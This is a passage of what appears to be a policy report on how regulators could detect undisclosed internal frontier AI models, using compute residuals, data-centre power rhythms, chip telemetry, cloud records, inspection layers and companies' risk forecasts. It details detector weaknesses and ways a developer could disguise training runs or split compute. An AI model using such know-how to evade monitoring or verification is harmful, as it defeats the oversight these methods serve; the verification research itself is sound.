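The larger difficulty is that Denain and Wu estimate spending on experiments by subtracting the final runs of released models from total research spending. They list "training models that are never released" as part of the remainder, so their figure for experiments already includes any undisclosed internal model. An analyst who subtracted this figure from the total would subtract the hidden model too, and so fail to detect it.

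To avoid this, the analyst needs an estimate of spending on experiments that doesn't come from the company's own total. One could take the ratio of spending on experiments to spending on final runs at other companies, or at the same company a few years earlier, and check whether current spending on experiments looks too high. But the ratio at MiniMax was less than half that at OpenAI, and no one knows which companies in the sample, if any, had large unreleased models at the time.

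Internal serving is just as hard to estimate. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni) reports that Anthropic's main internal platform was running about 30,000 AI agents on research and engineering tasks at any given moment in August 2026. Those agents need chips, but no customer pays for them, so revenue figures don't reflect their use. An outsider cannot convert the number of agents into chip-hours without knowing which model they run, how fast they work and how long their tasks are.

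### How large a hidden run would have to be

If the errors in the separate terms are independent, the error in the residual is the square root of the sum of their squares. The figures below are illustrative, with a total error similar to that of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI and a division of work loosely based on Anthropic's.

| Term | Share of total compute | Standard error, in percentage points of the total |
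|---|---|---|
| Total work | 100% | 16 |
| Serving | 30% | 3 |
| Known training runs | 7% | 3 |
| Experiments and internal use | 60% | 12 |
| Residual | 3% | about 20 |

The 12 points assumed for experiments is generous, given how little outsiders know about them. Even so, the residual is 3 per cent with an error of 20 points. For the illustrative company, 3 per cent is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train four models at the EU threshold, but a slight overestimate of the number of chips could easily produce the same residual.

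Suppose that the regulator raises an alarm whenever the residual is too large to be a likely accident, and accepts a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. With bell-shaped errors, a company that is hiding nothing will show a residual more than 1.645 standard errors above zero 5 per cent of the time. If the standard error is 20 per cent of all compute, the alarm has to be set at 33 per cent. A hidden run of exactly that size would set it off only half the time, since an error in the other direction would be equally likely. To be caught 95 per cent of the time, the run has to be another 1.645 standard errors larger:

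(1.645 + 1.645) × 20% ≈ 66% of all compute.

For the illustrative company, the test would reach 95 per cent detection only if the hidden run used about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or ninety times the threshold. At Anthropic, a run detectable at that rate would have taken all the compute the company did not use to serve customers in the first half of 2026, leaving none for experiments or for any model it planned to sell. No company with a working business could hide a run of that size, so the test would almost never reach 95 per cent detection in practice.

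The next table gives the chance of detecting hidden runs of various sizes at the same company, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 5 per cent.

| Hidden run (FLOP) | Share of total | Standard error 20% | Standard error 6% | Standard error 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 0.7% | 5% | 6% | 18% |
| 10²⁶ | 7% | 10% | 34% | over 99% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 37% | 58% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 9 × 10²⁶ | 66% | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |

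With a 20 per cent error, a run at the EU threshold hardly changes the chance of an alarm. A run ten times larger raises it from 5 to 10 per cent. To detect the threshold-sized run 95 per cent of the time, the analyst would need to know the residual to within about 0.2 per cent of total compute.

Averaging four quarterly estimates would halve the error if the estimates were independent, but most of the errors would recur every quarter. If an analyst has misunderstood what OpenAI's power figures include, for example, every estimate will be off in the same direction. Comparing one quarter with the next removes some of the shared error and could show a sudden change, but chips, customers and research spending are all growing so fast that sudden changes are normal.

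### Why the residual is hard to interpret

Even an exact residual would be a total, and very different activities can add up to the same total. A company could spend 10²⁶ FLOP on one secret model ten times over the threshold, or on a hundred experiments of 10²⁴ FLOP that produced nothing worth keeping. Erben and colleagues recommend that a model's training compute include the work that directly contributes to updating its weights. Under that approach, separate experiments would not add up to a single model over the threshold.

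Heavy research spending is also weak evidence of a giant training run. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. But Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, because OpenAI's research spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. An analyst who saw only the increase in spending might have expected a larger model.

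Post-training makes it harder to separate training from serving. In reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, the model attempts a task many times and the developer rewards the better attempts. Most of the work is running the model, as in serving, and it uses the chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix, which suggests the figure is uncertain. If 100,000 of the illustrative company's chips ran for 30 days, they would do 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 5 per cent utilisation and seven times as much at 35 per cent. An outsider who knew exactly how many chips the company had used, and for how long, could therefore still be badly wrong about the training compute.

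Distillation spreads the compute for a model over several categories. The larger model generates examples, which looks like serving, and the smaller one learns from them in a training run that uses little compute. If the larger model is secret, most of the compute behind the smaller one doesn't appear in the smaller one's training records. The examples can also come from another company. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Anthropic's serving compute therefore helped train a competitor's model.

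Analysts cannot avoid these problems by assigning particular chips to particular uses. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude* that Anthropic was running Claude on a million Trainium2 chips in October 2025. Most of them served users, but some switched to training in the evening and paused it the next day when demand returned. If a quarter of the chips trained for eight hours a night at 35 per cent of their peak speed, an analyst who counted them all as serving users would miss about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training in 90 days, thirty times the EU threshold.

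### What a company's own ledger would add

The company itself can avoid most of these errors because it can record what each chip does. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies keep a database of every job that runs on their chips. Each entry would give the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs would also include the code and data, and entries for serving jobs would name the model. The company would convert the chip-hours into a common unit such as H100 equivalents, sort the jobs by purpose, and estimate how much capacity stood idle because of breakdowns, spare machines or new racks awaiting use. It might publish the totals every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

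The ledger is meant to verify a slowdown in AI development, but it would also help to find a hidden model. It would provide a chip count and a list of experiments in place of estimates and guesses. In the example ledger, 64 per cent of compute goes to research that makes models more capable, 19 per cent goes to serving customers and 7 per cent is idle. Another 2 per cent serves customers and then feeds back into training, but outsiders would have counted it only as serving customers.

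Dean and Larsen consider their basic scheme too easy to cheat. They think additional auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent, even if a company were trying hard to deceive. If that figure is treated as a standard error, a hidden run would have a 95 per cent chance of being detected once it used about 20 per cent of all compute, down from 66 per cent. For the illustrative company, this is 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, still far above the EU threshold.

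The job records would be more useful than the smaller error. An auditor with access to them could see a run of 10²⁵ FLOP directly, as one job or a set of related jobs taking about 8 million chip-hours, instead of inferring it by subtraction. To hide it, the company would have to leave the run out of the records, describe it as something else, or use chips outside the ledger. The last two are among the weaknesses that worry Dean and Larsen most, since either can happen without an explicit lie. They suggest having the company state, in a document that carries legal liability, that it is doing neither.

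Companies have begun to release figures of this kind voluntarily, though in much less detail. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that laboratories publish how they allocate compute. Anthropic reported that about 6 per cent of its AI research compute went to safety work in a sample week in July. It did not disclose the total, and readers cannot tell from the percentage how many models the other 94 per cent produced. Technology need not prevent more detailed disclosure. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* includes the amount of compute and its division between training and serving among the things that outsiders could verify now or in the near future, through audits and records that are hard to falsify.

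### Checking declared and undeclared runs

The study by Erben and colleagues also covers two ways a company might evade the AI Act. It might understate the training compute of a model it has declared, or leave a model undeclared.

To check a declared model, the regulator would compare two estimates of its training compute. The hardware-based estimate uses the number and speed of the chips, their utilisation and the length of the training run. The parameter-based estimate uses the model's design. Training a standard language model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter (an adjustable weight) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its training data. A model with 300 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore have used about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The regulator could add a third estimate based on the run's energy use.

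Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the estimates as evidence of non-compliance. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a smaller gap is hard to attribute to fraud. A company that had used 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore report just under the 10²⁵ threshold without exceeding the normal disagreement between methods. The comparison requires little extra work because it uses documents that providers already have to keep. But the provider supplies all the numbers and could make a false set agree. Cloud companies' records would be more independent, although a customer's total chip-hours give only an upper limit on the size of its training runs.

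Checking declarations cannot rule out undeclared runs, so Erben and colleagues would begin by finding out who has enough chips to carry one out. Cloud providers could be required to identify their largest customers, much as banks are under money-laundering rules. Regulators could also map the world's large computing clusters using public statements (such as Meta's announcement that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s), compulsory reports from owners and chip vendors' records of large sales. As a last resort, they could use satellite images and other intelligence. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, equivalent to 100,000 of the illustrative company's chips.

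Such a map would be most useful for finding an unknown developer, because few organisations have clusters of this size. The AI Office would learn little from it about OpenAI or Google, since it already knows they could train a model above the threshold. The Commission would also need help from other governments, above all the United States, to cover the roughly three-quarters of data centres that are outside Europe.

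A regulator could also, in theory, estimate a model's pretraining compute from its test scores, which tend to improve predictably as compute increases. This could expose a released model whose provider had understated its size. If nobody outside the company can test the model, the regulator would first have to obtain the scores.

The strongest option that Erben and colleagues discuss is for chips to log their own activity, for inspectors to examine the logs regularly, and for authorities to track the chips from the factory onwards so that none go missing. In principle, this could catch both understated and undeclared runs without relying on the company's account. When the study appeared in October 2025, the technology was not yet available, and using it everywhere would require governments, chipmakers, cloud providers and AI companies to cooperate.

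## Telling training from other work by power use and cloud records

A training run at the EU threshold is hard to find by residual compute because it is a small part of a company's total computing, but it may take up most of one data centre while it lasts. At 35 per cent utilisation, 100,000 chips would need about 80 hours to do 10²⁵ FLOP. Anyone who could tell what kind of work the chips were doing would have that long to notice the run. The evidence could come from second-to-second changes in the site's power use, or from cloud companies' records of their customers' jobs.

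### Why training makes power use rise and fall

To train a large model, a company divides each batch of data among thousands of chips. Each chip calculates how the weights should change to fit its share of the data. The chips must then exchange and combine their results before any of them can start on the next batch, so they switch between calculating and exchanging almost in unison. Because they draw much more power while calculating, the power use of the whole data centre rises and falls, typically about once a second.

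The swings in power can be very large. *EasyRider* (2026), a proposal for power supplies that would shield the grid from them, gives the example of a 50,000-chip job that draws 35 megawatts while computing and 7 megawatts while exchanging data. Engineers at Meta describe the same effect in a 150-megawatt data centre with 83,000 chips. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026) warn in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* that such swings could destabilise the grid and damage equipment when one job uses most of the site.

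Serving also makes power use fluctuate, but not in step across chips. Requests arrive at different times and need answers of different lengths, and the software keeps adding new requests to a batch as old ones finish. Separate copies of the model don't need to wait for each other. If 10,000 machines fluctuate independently, their variations partly cancel, and the total fluctuates only about 100 times as much as one machine (the square root of 10,000), compared with 10,000 times as much if they all rise and fall together.

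### Finding the rhythm with a power meter

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied whether a regulator could find this rhythm with one power meter on a data centre's supply, in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. They had no recordings from a real facility, so they simulated the power readings. They modelled training using *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), in which chips compute for 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle and use about 30 per cent less power for the rest. This drop is much smaller than the one in the *EasyRider* example.

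In the simulated data centre, one main job used 90 per cent of the AI computing power, while four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. The main job was training in half of the recordings and serving in the other half. The detector had to use five minutes of readings to determine which it was.

The rhythm of a real training run drifts, which makes it harder to detect. One overheating chip or congested network link slows all the other chips, sometimes for hours. A standard test for a single fixed frequency detected 98 per cent of runs when the rhythm was perfectly steady, but only 23 per cent when it typically drifted by 0.4 cycles a second.

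Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method that sonar operators and astronomers developed for following a drifting tone. It divides the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each, and measures how strong the power swings are at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then picks one frequency in each frame so that the resulting path has the highest possible score:

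score = average over frames of [ln(strength at chosen frequency ÷ median strength) − steps moved since the last frame]

One step is 0.0625 cycles a second. A path that follows a real rhythm stays on strong frequencies and rarely moves. In a recording of serving, the strongest frequency changes at random, so a path either loses points for many jumps or includes weak frequencies. The researchers set the alarm at a score of about 0.91, which 1 per cent of serving recordings exceeded. A perfectly steady rhythm about two and a half times as strong as the median would reach that score.

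At this false-alarm rate, the detector found every run when the drift was 0.4 cycles a second or less, and 96 per cent of runs at the largest drift tested. It needs a meter that takes a reading at least twice a second, with each reading averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32 per cent. If a cycle lasts one second, each of those averages covers one whole cycle, so the readings hardly change. Meta's monitoring system reads its power equipment every one to three seconds, which suggests that a regulator could not rely on existing records and would need new meters.

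A 1 per cent false-alarm rate is too high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a site that only served customers would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the windows. For each one they find p, roughly the fraction of 5,000 training-free windows that scored at least as high, and multiply a running total, which starts at 1, by 1/(2√p). An average window (p = 0.5) multiplies the total by 0.7, and one in the top 1 per cent multiplies it by at least 5. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000, so five such windows in a row are enough. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, it sounded three times.

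They also simulated companies that were trying to hide a training run. The detector still caught the strongest attempt in 87 per cent of day-long runs, and that attempt raised the compute needed to reach the same result by 93 per cent. Another attempt raised it by 267 per cent and was caught every time. These increases were measured on a model with only 30 million parameters, and could be quite different for a frontier model.

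### Measuring closer to the chips

Other researchers have taken real measurements, but on very few chips. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software told training, serving and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Gargiulo and Kulp expect a regulator would need physical access to the chips and probably a permanent presence on site.

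Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, instead used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, they distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent when someone had disguised the training and the detection software had no examples of that disguise to learn from. The company's own software handles these readings, so a regulator could trust them only if the chips were protected against tampering.

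The 98.2 per cent figure comes with a false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent, so a single check of 100,000 chips that were only serving customers would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them. A regulator would therefore have to look for thousands of chips that all appeared to be training at once. Neither study shows how well that would work, since the largest tests used eight chips.

A more recent method, described in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), detects training without needing examples of it. Kimpson recorded the current of one chip while it did permitted work, then flagged any current that looked different. This caught all 188 periods of training hidden among serving, usually within about three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The method depends on the initial recordings being complete and honestly made, and the regulator would have to make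 them on the company's own chips.

A meter on the whole site gives less detail than any of these methods, but it requires one installation instead of thousands. It is also the only method that relies directly on large numbers of chips working in sync.

### What an alarm would mean

An alarm from the site's meter would show that something there was using power in a regular cycle, which might not be training. Kimpson and colleagues tested three classifiers on five simulated loads that were not real training runs, including an ordinary program with a similar cycle and requests arriving at regular intervals. Each classifier labelled every load as training at least 97 per cent of the time. Running a large set of test questions through a finished model might produce a similar pattern.

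The detector could also miss training that nobody was trying to hide. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of real jobs whose power swings repeat anywhere from once a second to once every tens of seconds. The detector searches only for cycles shorter than about 3.3 seconds, though the regulator could extend the search by using longer frames. Companies also have good reasons to remove the swings. Meta's engineers tested software that evens out power use to protect the grid, and it removed the training pulses completely while slowing the work by less than 3 per cent. If such software became standard, power readings might show no rhythm at a site that trained models every day.

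The simulation assumes the site has declared that it mainly serves models. At a data centre where a company openly trains models, the alarm would sound almost constantly. At the sites where Anthropic switched some of its Trainium chips from serving to training in the evening, it might sound every night. To find an undisclosed run at either kind of site, the regulator would need a list of the company's declared runs, with dates and places, and would look for a run missing from it.

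A company may have an innocent reason for not declaring a run. It may have had no duty to declare it, or the run may have been a large experiment, or have failed and left no usable model. Power readings show roughly when a run began and ended, but not which model the chips were training. Together with the number of chips on the site, those times give a rough upper limit on the run's training compute. This limit could rule out a model over the EU threshold, but could not prove that one existed.

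Much of the work on an internal model leaves no such mark. Serving a finished model to staff looks like serving any other model, so a meter installed after the training run would not reveal it. Reinforcement learning also resembles serving, and Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate it. The extra training behind an internal variant may go unnoticed too, because they set the alarm level to ignore small runs, each using just over 1 per cent of the AI power in the simulation.

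### What cloud providers already record

The cloud companies that OpenAI and Anthropic rent chips from have some information about how those chips are used. According to *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026), cloud providers usually record which chips a customer has reserved and for how long, how much data passes between the machines and in and out of the data centre, and how much energy the work uses. Some also record how busy the chips and their memory are. Providers know who the customer is from billing and login details. To protect customers' privacy, they do not collect the code, the training data or the settings of a training run.

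Seferis and Fist want to use these records against "compute structuring", in which a developer splits a training run among several accounts or providers so that no part reaches a reporting threshold. They take the name from banking, where criminals split a large payment into small ones for the same reason.

Under the proposal, a cloud provider would check each job's total operations, its operations per second and the rate at which data moves between its machines. A job over the limit on all three would count as training, and a job over one or two as potential training. The provider would then add up the operations of a customer's suspicious jobs if they ran one after another, or ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. For example, three jobs of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP are each below the EU threshold of 10²⁵, but together they total 1.2 × 10²⁵. The limit for a single job therefore has to be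 far below the legal threshold. The proposed limit is 10²⁴ operations for a legal threshold of 10²⁶.

Seferis and Fist mainly argue that disguising a training job can add work but cannot remove the work training needs, so the totals would still reveal it. They have not tested the method on any provider's records. It assumes that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training, that all of them verify their customers' identities, and that they report large jobs to each other or to a central body. Such reporting hardly exists yet, and Seferis and Fist see the obstacle as mainly political. They accept that the method could fail if developers learned to train the parts of a frontier model with very little data passing between them. Rahman and Tajdari add that each provider must be able to recognise training on its own chips, which their results suggest is possible but not certain when a customer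 disguises it.

This approach, like the map of large clusters that Erben and colleagues propose, would help most with a developer that the regulator has never heard of. A large AI company does not need to split its training among accounts, and its ordinary serving work would exceed the limits for total operations and speed every day, so most of its work would count as potential training. The amount of data passing between machines might better distinguish training from serving, because a large training run connects far more machines than serving one copy of a model does.

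The records may also lack information the proposal needs. If a company reserves a whole cluster for a year and schedules its own jobs on it, the provider might have only one year-long entry for all of them. Google and Meta own many of the chips they train on, so they hold the records of that work themselves.

### Where these methods fit in a wider scheme

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six layers of checks that states could use to verify each other's compliance with rules on large-scale AI. They designed the layers to be largely independent, so that a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat.

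| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Security features in AI chips | Chips log their own activity for confidential checking | Chip security is weak, and fixing it could mean replacing the chips |
| 2. Network taps | Devices that both sides have inspected copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
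| 3. Analog sensors | Meters measure power and other physical signals, to check that declared work accounts for all the computing | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for separate trusted computers |
| 4. Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| 5. Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie successfully |
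| 6. National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence, if necessary in secret | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Power meters belong to the third layer. Baker and colleagues would use them mainly for a version of compute accounting, in which inspectors rerun samples of the declared work on trusted chips, then check whether the site used more power than that work required. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* that power data alone sets only a weak limit on how much hidden computing could have taken place. Detecting the rhythm of training is easier because it does not require estimating the total amount of computing.

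The built-in chip readings that Rahman and Tajdari used belong to the first layer. Cloud records resemble the second layer because they include the volume of data passing between machines, but they are not themselves a layer in the scheme, and they come from a company that may depend on the customer for much of its business. An inspector who had both power readings and cloud records could compare them, for instance by checking whether metered power use showed a training rhythm at the same time as the provider's records showed heavy traffic between machines.

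The scheme is for states that have agreed to let each other's inspectors in. Baker and colleagues warn that many of the technologies in the first three layers still need to be built or thoroughly tested. The layers that depend on people need the least preparation.

### Who could install meters or demand records

An AI company could let a regulator install a meter, and so could the cloud provider or landlord that runs the site. If they refused, a government with authority over the site would have to compel them. For many of the most important data centres, that would be the US government.

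American authorities are already extending their control over data centres' power use, but their aim is to keep the grid stable. On 16 July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC, which writes reliability standards for the grid, to propose mandatory standards for AI data centres and similar loads by the end of the year (POWER Magazine, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, 2026). FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said these sites can change their demand almost instantly, which threatens the grid's stability. NERC's proposed standards passed their final ballot in October (Patel, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*, 2026). In November, NERC and the grid operator PJM sent separate proposals to FERC (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

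Grid measurements could in principle help to detect training. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) proposes that grid operators use their own readings to recognise synchronised AI loads, including a single job running across several sites. But grid operators collect these readings to keep the electricity supply stable, and have no duty to look for AI models or to share what they find with EU regulators. They also have good reason to make data centres smooth out the power swings that this method relies on.

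The AI Act does not require power metering. Its information requests go to the provider of a model, not to the provider's electricity or cloud supplier. EU energy-efficiency law requires larger data centres in the Union to report their energy use, but only once a year, and an annual total cannot show a pattern that repeats every second. For a site in the United States, the AI Office would have to get power readings or cloud records from the AI company, or from American authorities or cloud providers willing to share them.

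## What a company's risk reports and forecasts give away

The AI Office can read what companies write about their models without installing a meter or asking American authorities for help. Companies that have signed the Code of Practice must send the office their safety frameworks, and some also publish long reports on the risks of their models, including a few unreleased ones. Companies write these documents to manage risk, but a careful reader can also search them for signs of a model the company has not mentioned.

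### The forecast that the Code requires

A safety framework sorts dangerous capabilities into risk tiers and sets safeguards for each. Measure 1.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) also requires the framework to include an estimate of when the company will "have a model that exceeds the highest systemic risk tier already reached" by its "existing models". The company must forecast this for every severe risk for which it has defined tiers. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts and estimates produced with other companies. It must justify the result and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

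The word "have" means that a forecast can come true without a release, since a company has a model once it has trained it. "Existing models" isn't limited to released ones either, and Measure 1.1 tells companies to consider the models they are developing and using as well as those they sell. On the natural reading, a company whose internal model has reached a new tier must count that tier as reached and forecast the next one. If a company's best released model is at tier 2 but its framework estimates when it will have a model above tier 3, it has come close to admitting that it has an unreleased model at tier 3. This would be stronger evidence than any date in the forecast. A company could object that the Code is a way of complying with the AI Act and so concerns only models that the Act covers, and it is disputed whether those include models never meant for release.

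Signatories must give the AI Office unredacted access to the framework, and to each update, within five business days of confirming it. The AI Act's confidentiality rules then apply, and the public may see much less. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it must show by other means that it complies with the Act, and the AI Office cannot count on receiving a forecast from it.

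METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the requirement into a form with blanks. For cyberattacks, the company fills in the probability that it will develop a model above its current highest tier within a certain number of months, along with the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of its estimate. It also gives its justification, assumptions and sources of uncertainty, and does the same for each of the other risks. Nobody could tell whether a forecast had come true without a clear definition of each tier, and METR suggests tiers that outsiders could measure. For example, a model reaches the cyber tier when it can solve half of the hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

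Companies' public predictions are usually less specific than METR's form. Sam Altman's goal of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 has a date but no probability or risk tier. Precise forecasts are also hard to make. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently predict how close a model would come to a danger threshold after a sixfold increase in scale, and had relied on rough predictions instead. The public log of changes to its safety framework still includes this admission (Anthropic, 2026).

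### When the forecast date passes

Suppose a company forecasts a 50 per cent chance of having a model above its highest cyber tier within 12 months and a 90 per cent chance within 30 months. If it has disclosed no such model after 12 months, it might be hiding one. But an honest company with a perfectly calibrated forecast would have no such model to disclose half the time at 12 months, and one time in ten at 30 months.

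The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If four companies each forecast all four, there would be 16 forecasts. Even if every forecast were well calibrated, about eight of the median dates and one or two of the 90th-percentile dates would pass with no such model in existence. People often make their ranges too narrow, which would produce more false alarms.

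The AI Office can learn more from a missed date than the public can, because it sees updates to the company's framework. The company has to keep that framework up to date, though it doesn't have to announce that it has reached a new tier. If a 90th-percentile date has passed and the company has revised neither the forecast nor the tier, it has at least neglected its framework, and the AI Office has good reason to ask why. Neglect is a plausible explanation because the Code allows up to 12 months between routine assessments, so a short forecast can expire before the next one is due.

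The company may also have decided that a model near the threshold falls short of it. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Another company could have reached the opposite conclusion from the same test results.

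A forecast can come true months before a release, so anyone who watches only for product launches will also be mistaken. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported on 30 November that the company was taking extra time to develop protections against hacking and might delay the model again in January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described the decision as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic had delayed the model's release without hiding the model.

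Many undisclosed internal models would not affect a company's forecasts, because they would fall within a tier the company had already reached. Model 2 was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, but Anthropic considered it a smaller leap than Mythos Preview, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering*. If Anthropic had kept such a model secret, its forecasts might have looked the same.

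### When a forecast suddenly moves closer

A company that has just tested a powerful internal model would have good reason to bring its forecast forward, say from 24 months to six. The AI Office could see the change, because the Code of Practice requires every new version of a framework to have a date, a version number and a log explaining what changed and why. An early framework assessment might also be informative, since one ground for it is that a model has developed, or is likely to develop, materially different capabilities. But a serious incident or a weakened safeguard can also prompt one.

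Forecasts also change for reasons unrelated to a secret model. A competitor may release something surprisingly good, or publicly measured progress may speed up. The Code lets companies use shared surveys and forecasts, so one new survey could bring several companies' dates forward in the same month. The AI Office can check for this by comparing all signatories' frameworks. A change only one company makes is more likely to come from something only that company knows.

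A forecast date can also move because the company has redefined the tier. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that its threshold for automated AI research referred to a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not a doubling in researchers' productivity. In May it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on each of the two updated thresholds. If a company had forecast when its models would reach thresholds like these, redefining them could have moved the expected dates by months without any change in the models.

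The AI Office should therefore be most interested when one company's date moves sharply, its rivals' dates do not, the tier's definition has not changed, and the company cites no public development to justify the move. Even this would not prove that a finished model existed. Good results on small test models could persuade a company, before it has trained its next model, that the model will pass the tier. The forecast would then reveal a plan. If the company intended to release the model in Europe, it would soon have to notify the Commission anyway.

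### Safeguards for a tier that no released model has reached

Some safeguards have to be in place before a model exists. METR's sample framework requires a company to protect its model weights against most malicious attackers before it develops a model at the cyber, biological or AI research tier. Before the company uses a model at the AI research tier internally, it must also have measures to limit and monitor what the model can do. A company that introduced these safeguards when none of its released models had reached the relevant tier might be preparing for an internal model at that tier, or already using one.

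However, the Code requires a company's framework to outline the safeguards the company would need at each tier, including tiers it has not reached. A description of future safeguards is therefore evidence only that the company is following the Code. Anthropic was publishing such plans before the Code existed. In October 2024, it described the ASL-3 safeguards it was building for more advanced models, and it first applied them about seven months later, to Claude Opus 4. The plan was very weak evidence that Anthropic already had a model at that tier.

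Companies also use safeguards as a precaution. METR notes that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all applied protections against biological misuse because their models might have reached the relevant threshold. If a company does this for models it has tested thoroughly and put on sale, it could do the same for a model it has barely started to train. The safeguards show what the company worried its models could do, which may be well beyond their actual abilities.

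Identity checks for customers and filters on public chatbots protect a product, so new ones suggest an upcoming release. Controls on what a company's own staff and AI agents can do are more relevant to an internal model, since customers never encounter them. Charnock and colleagues' proposal gives the example of the 24 hours of safety testing that Anthropic did before deploying Claude Mythos Preview widely inside the company. If outsiders had known about this test at the time, they could have inferred that Anthropic had a new model and considered it unusually risky.

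Most internal controls are less specific. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company extended its monitoring to most of its internal use of frontier AI agents, and that it had paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning on "pre-release models" for several weeks. The announcement confirms that Anthropic had more than one unreleased model in training. But every company that regularly launches frontier models has the next ones in training, so this reveals almost nothing about whether one of them was unusual or unknown to the AI Office.

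### Reports that cover models they do not name

A risk report may contain claims about "our models" or "all models in internal use" but test results for only a few of them. The August Risk Report discusses Mythos 5 and two unreleased successors, Model 1 and Model 2. Its table of contents also lists a section on "Models other than Mythos 5 and Model 2" and notes on how the report covers unreleased models. A reader could easily suspect that this general wording covers a more capable model that the report doesn't name.

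Companies usually use such wording for convenience. A chapter on each of Anthropic's many exploratory models would make a report very long, and the August one already ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A company may also want its analysis to remain valid for later models that resemble the ones it has tested, and general wording can allow that.

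Narrow wording in a risk report can hint at an undisclosed model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February report made its case only for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. The case didn't cover stronger models, which turned out to include Claude Mythos Preview. When a company limits its assurances to models up to a certain level, the AI Office can ask whether it has one above that level. The limit may only reflect careful drafting, since a company can't vouch for models it hasn't built, but a truthful answer would settle whether a stronger model exists.

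Redactions are harder to interpret. Anthropic promises to mark every redaction in the public version of a risk report and, where it can, to give a brief reason. The contents page of its February report has an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]", two places below a list of all Claude models. The appendix could concern an unreleased model, but it could equally concern security measures, a business partner or a training method, all of which Anthropic's policy allows it to withhold. Readers can ask Anthropic about the appendix, but they can't work out its subject from the redaction alone.

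### Whether scrutiny would make forecasts vaguer

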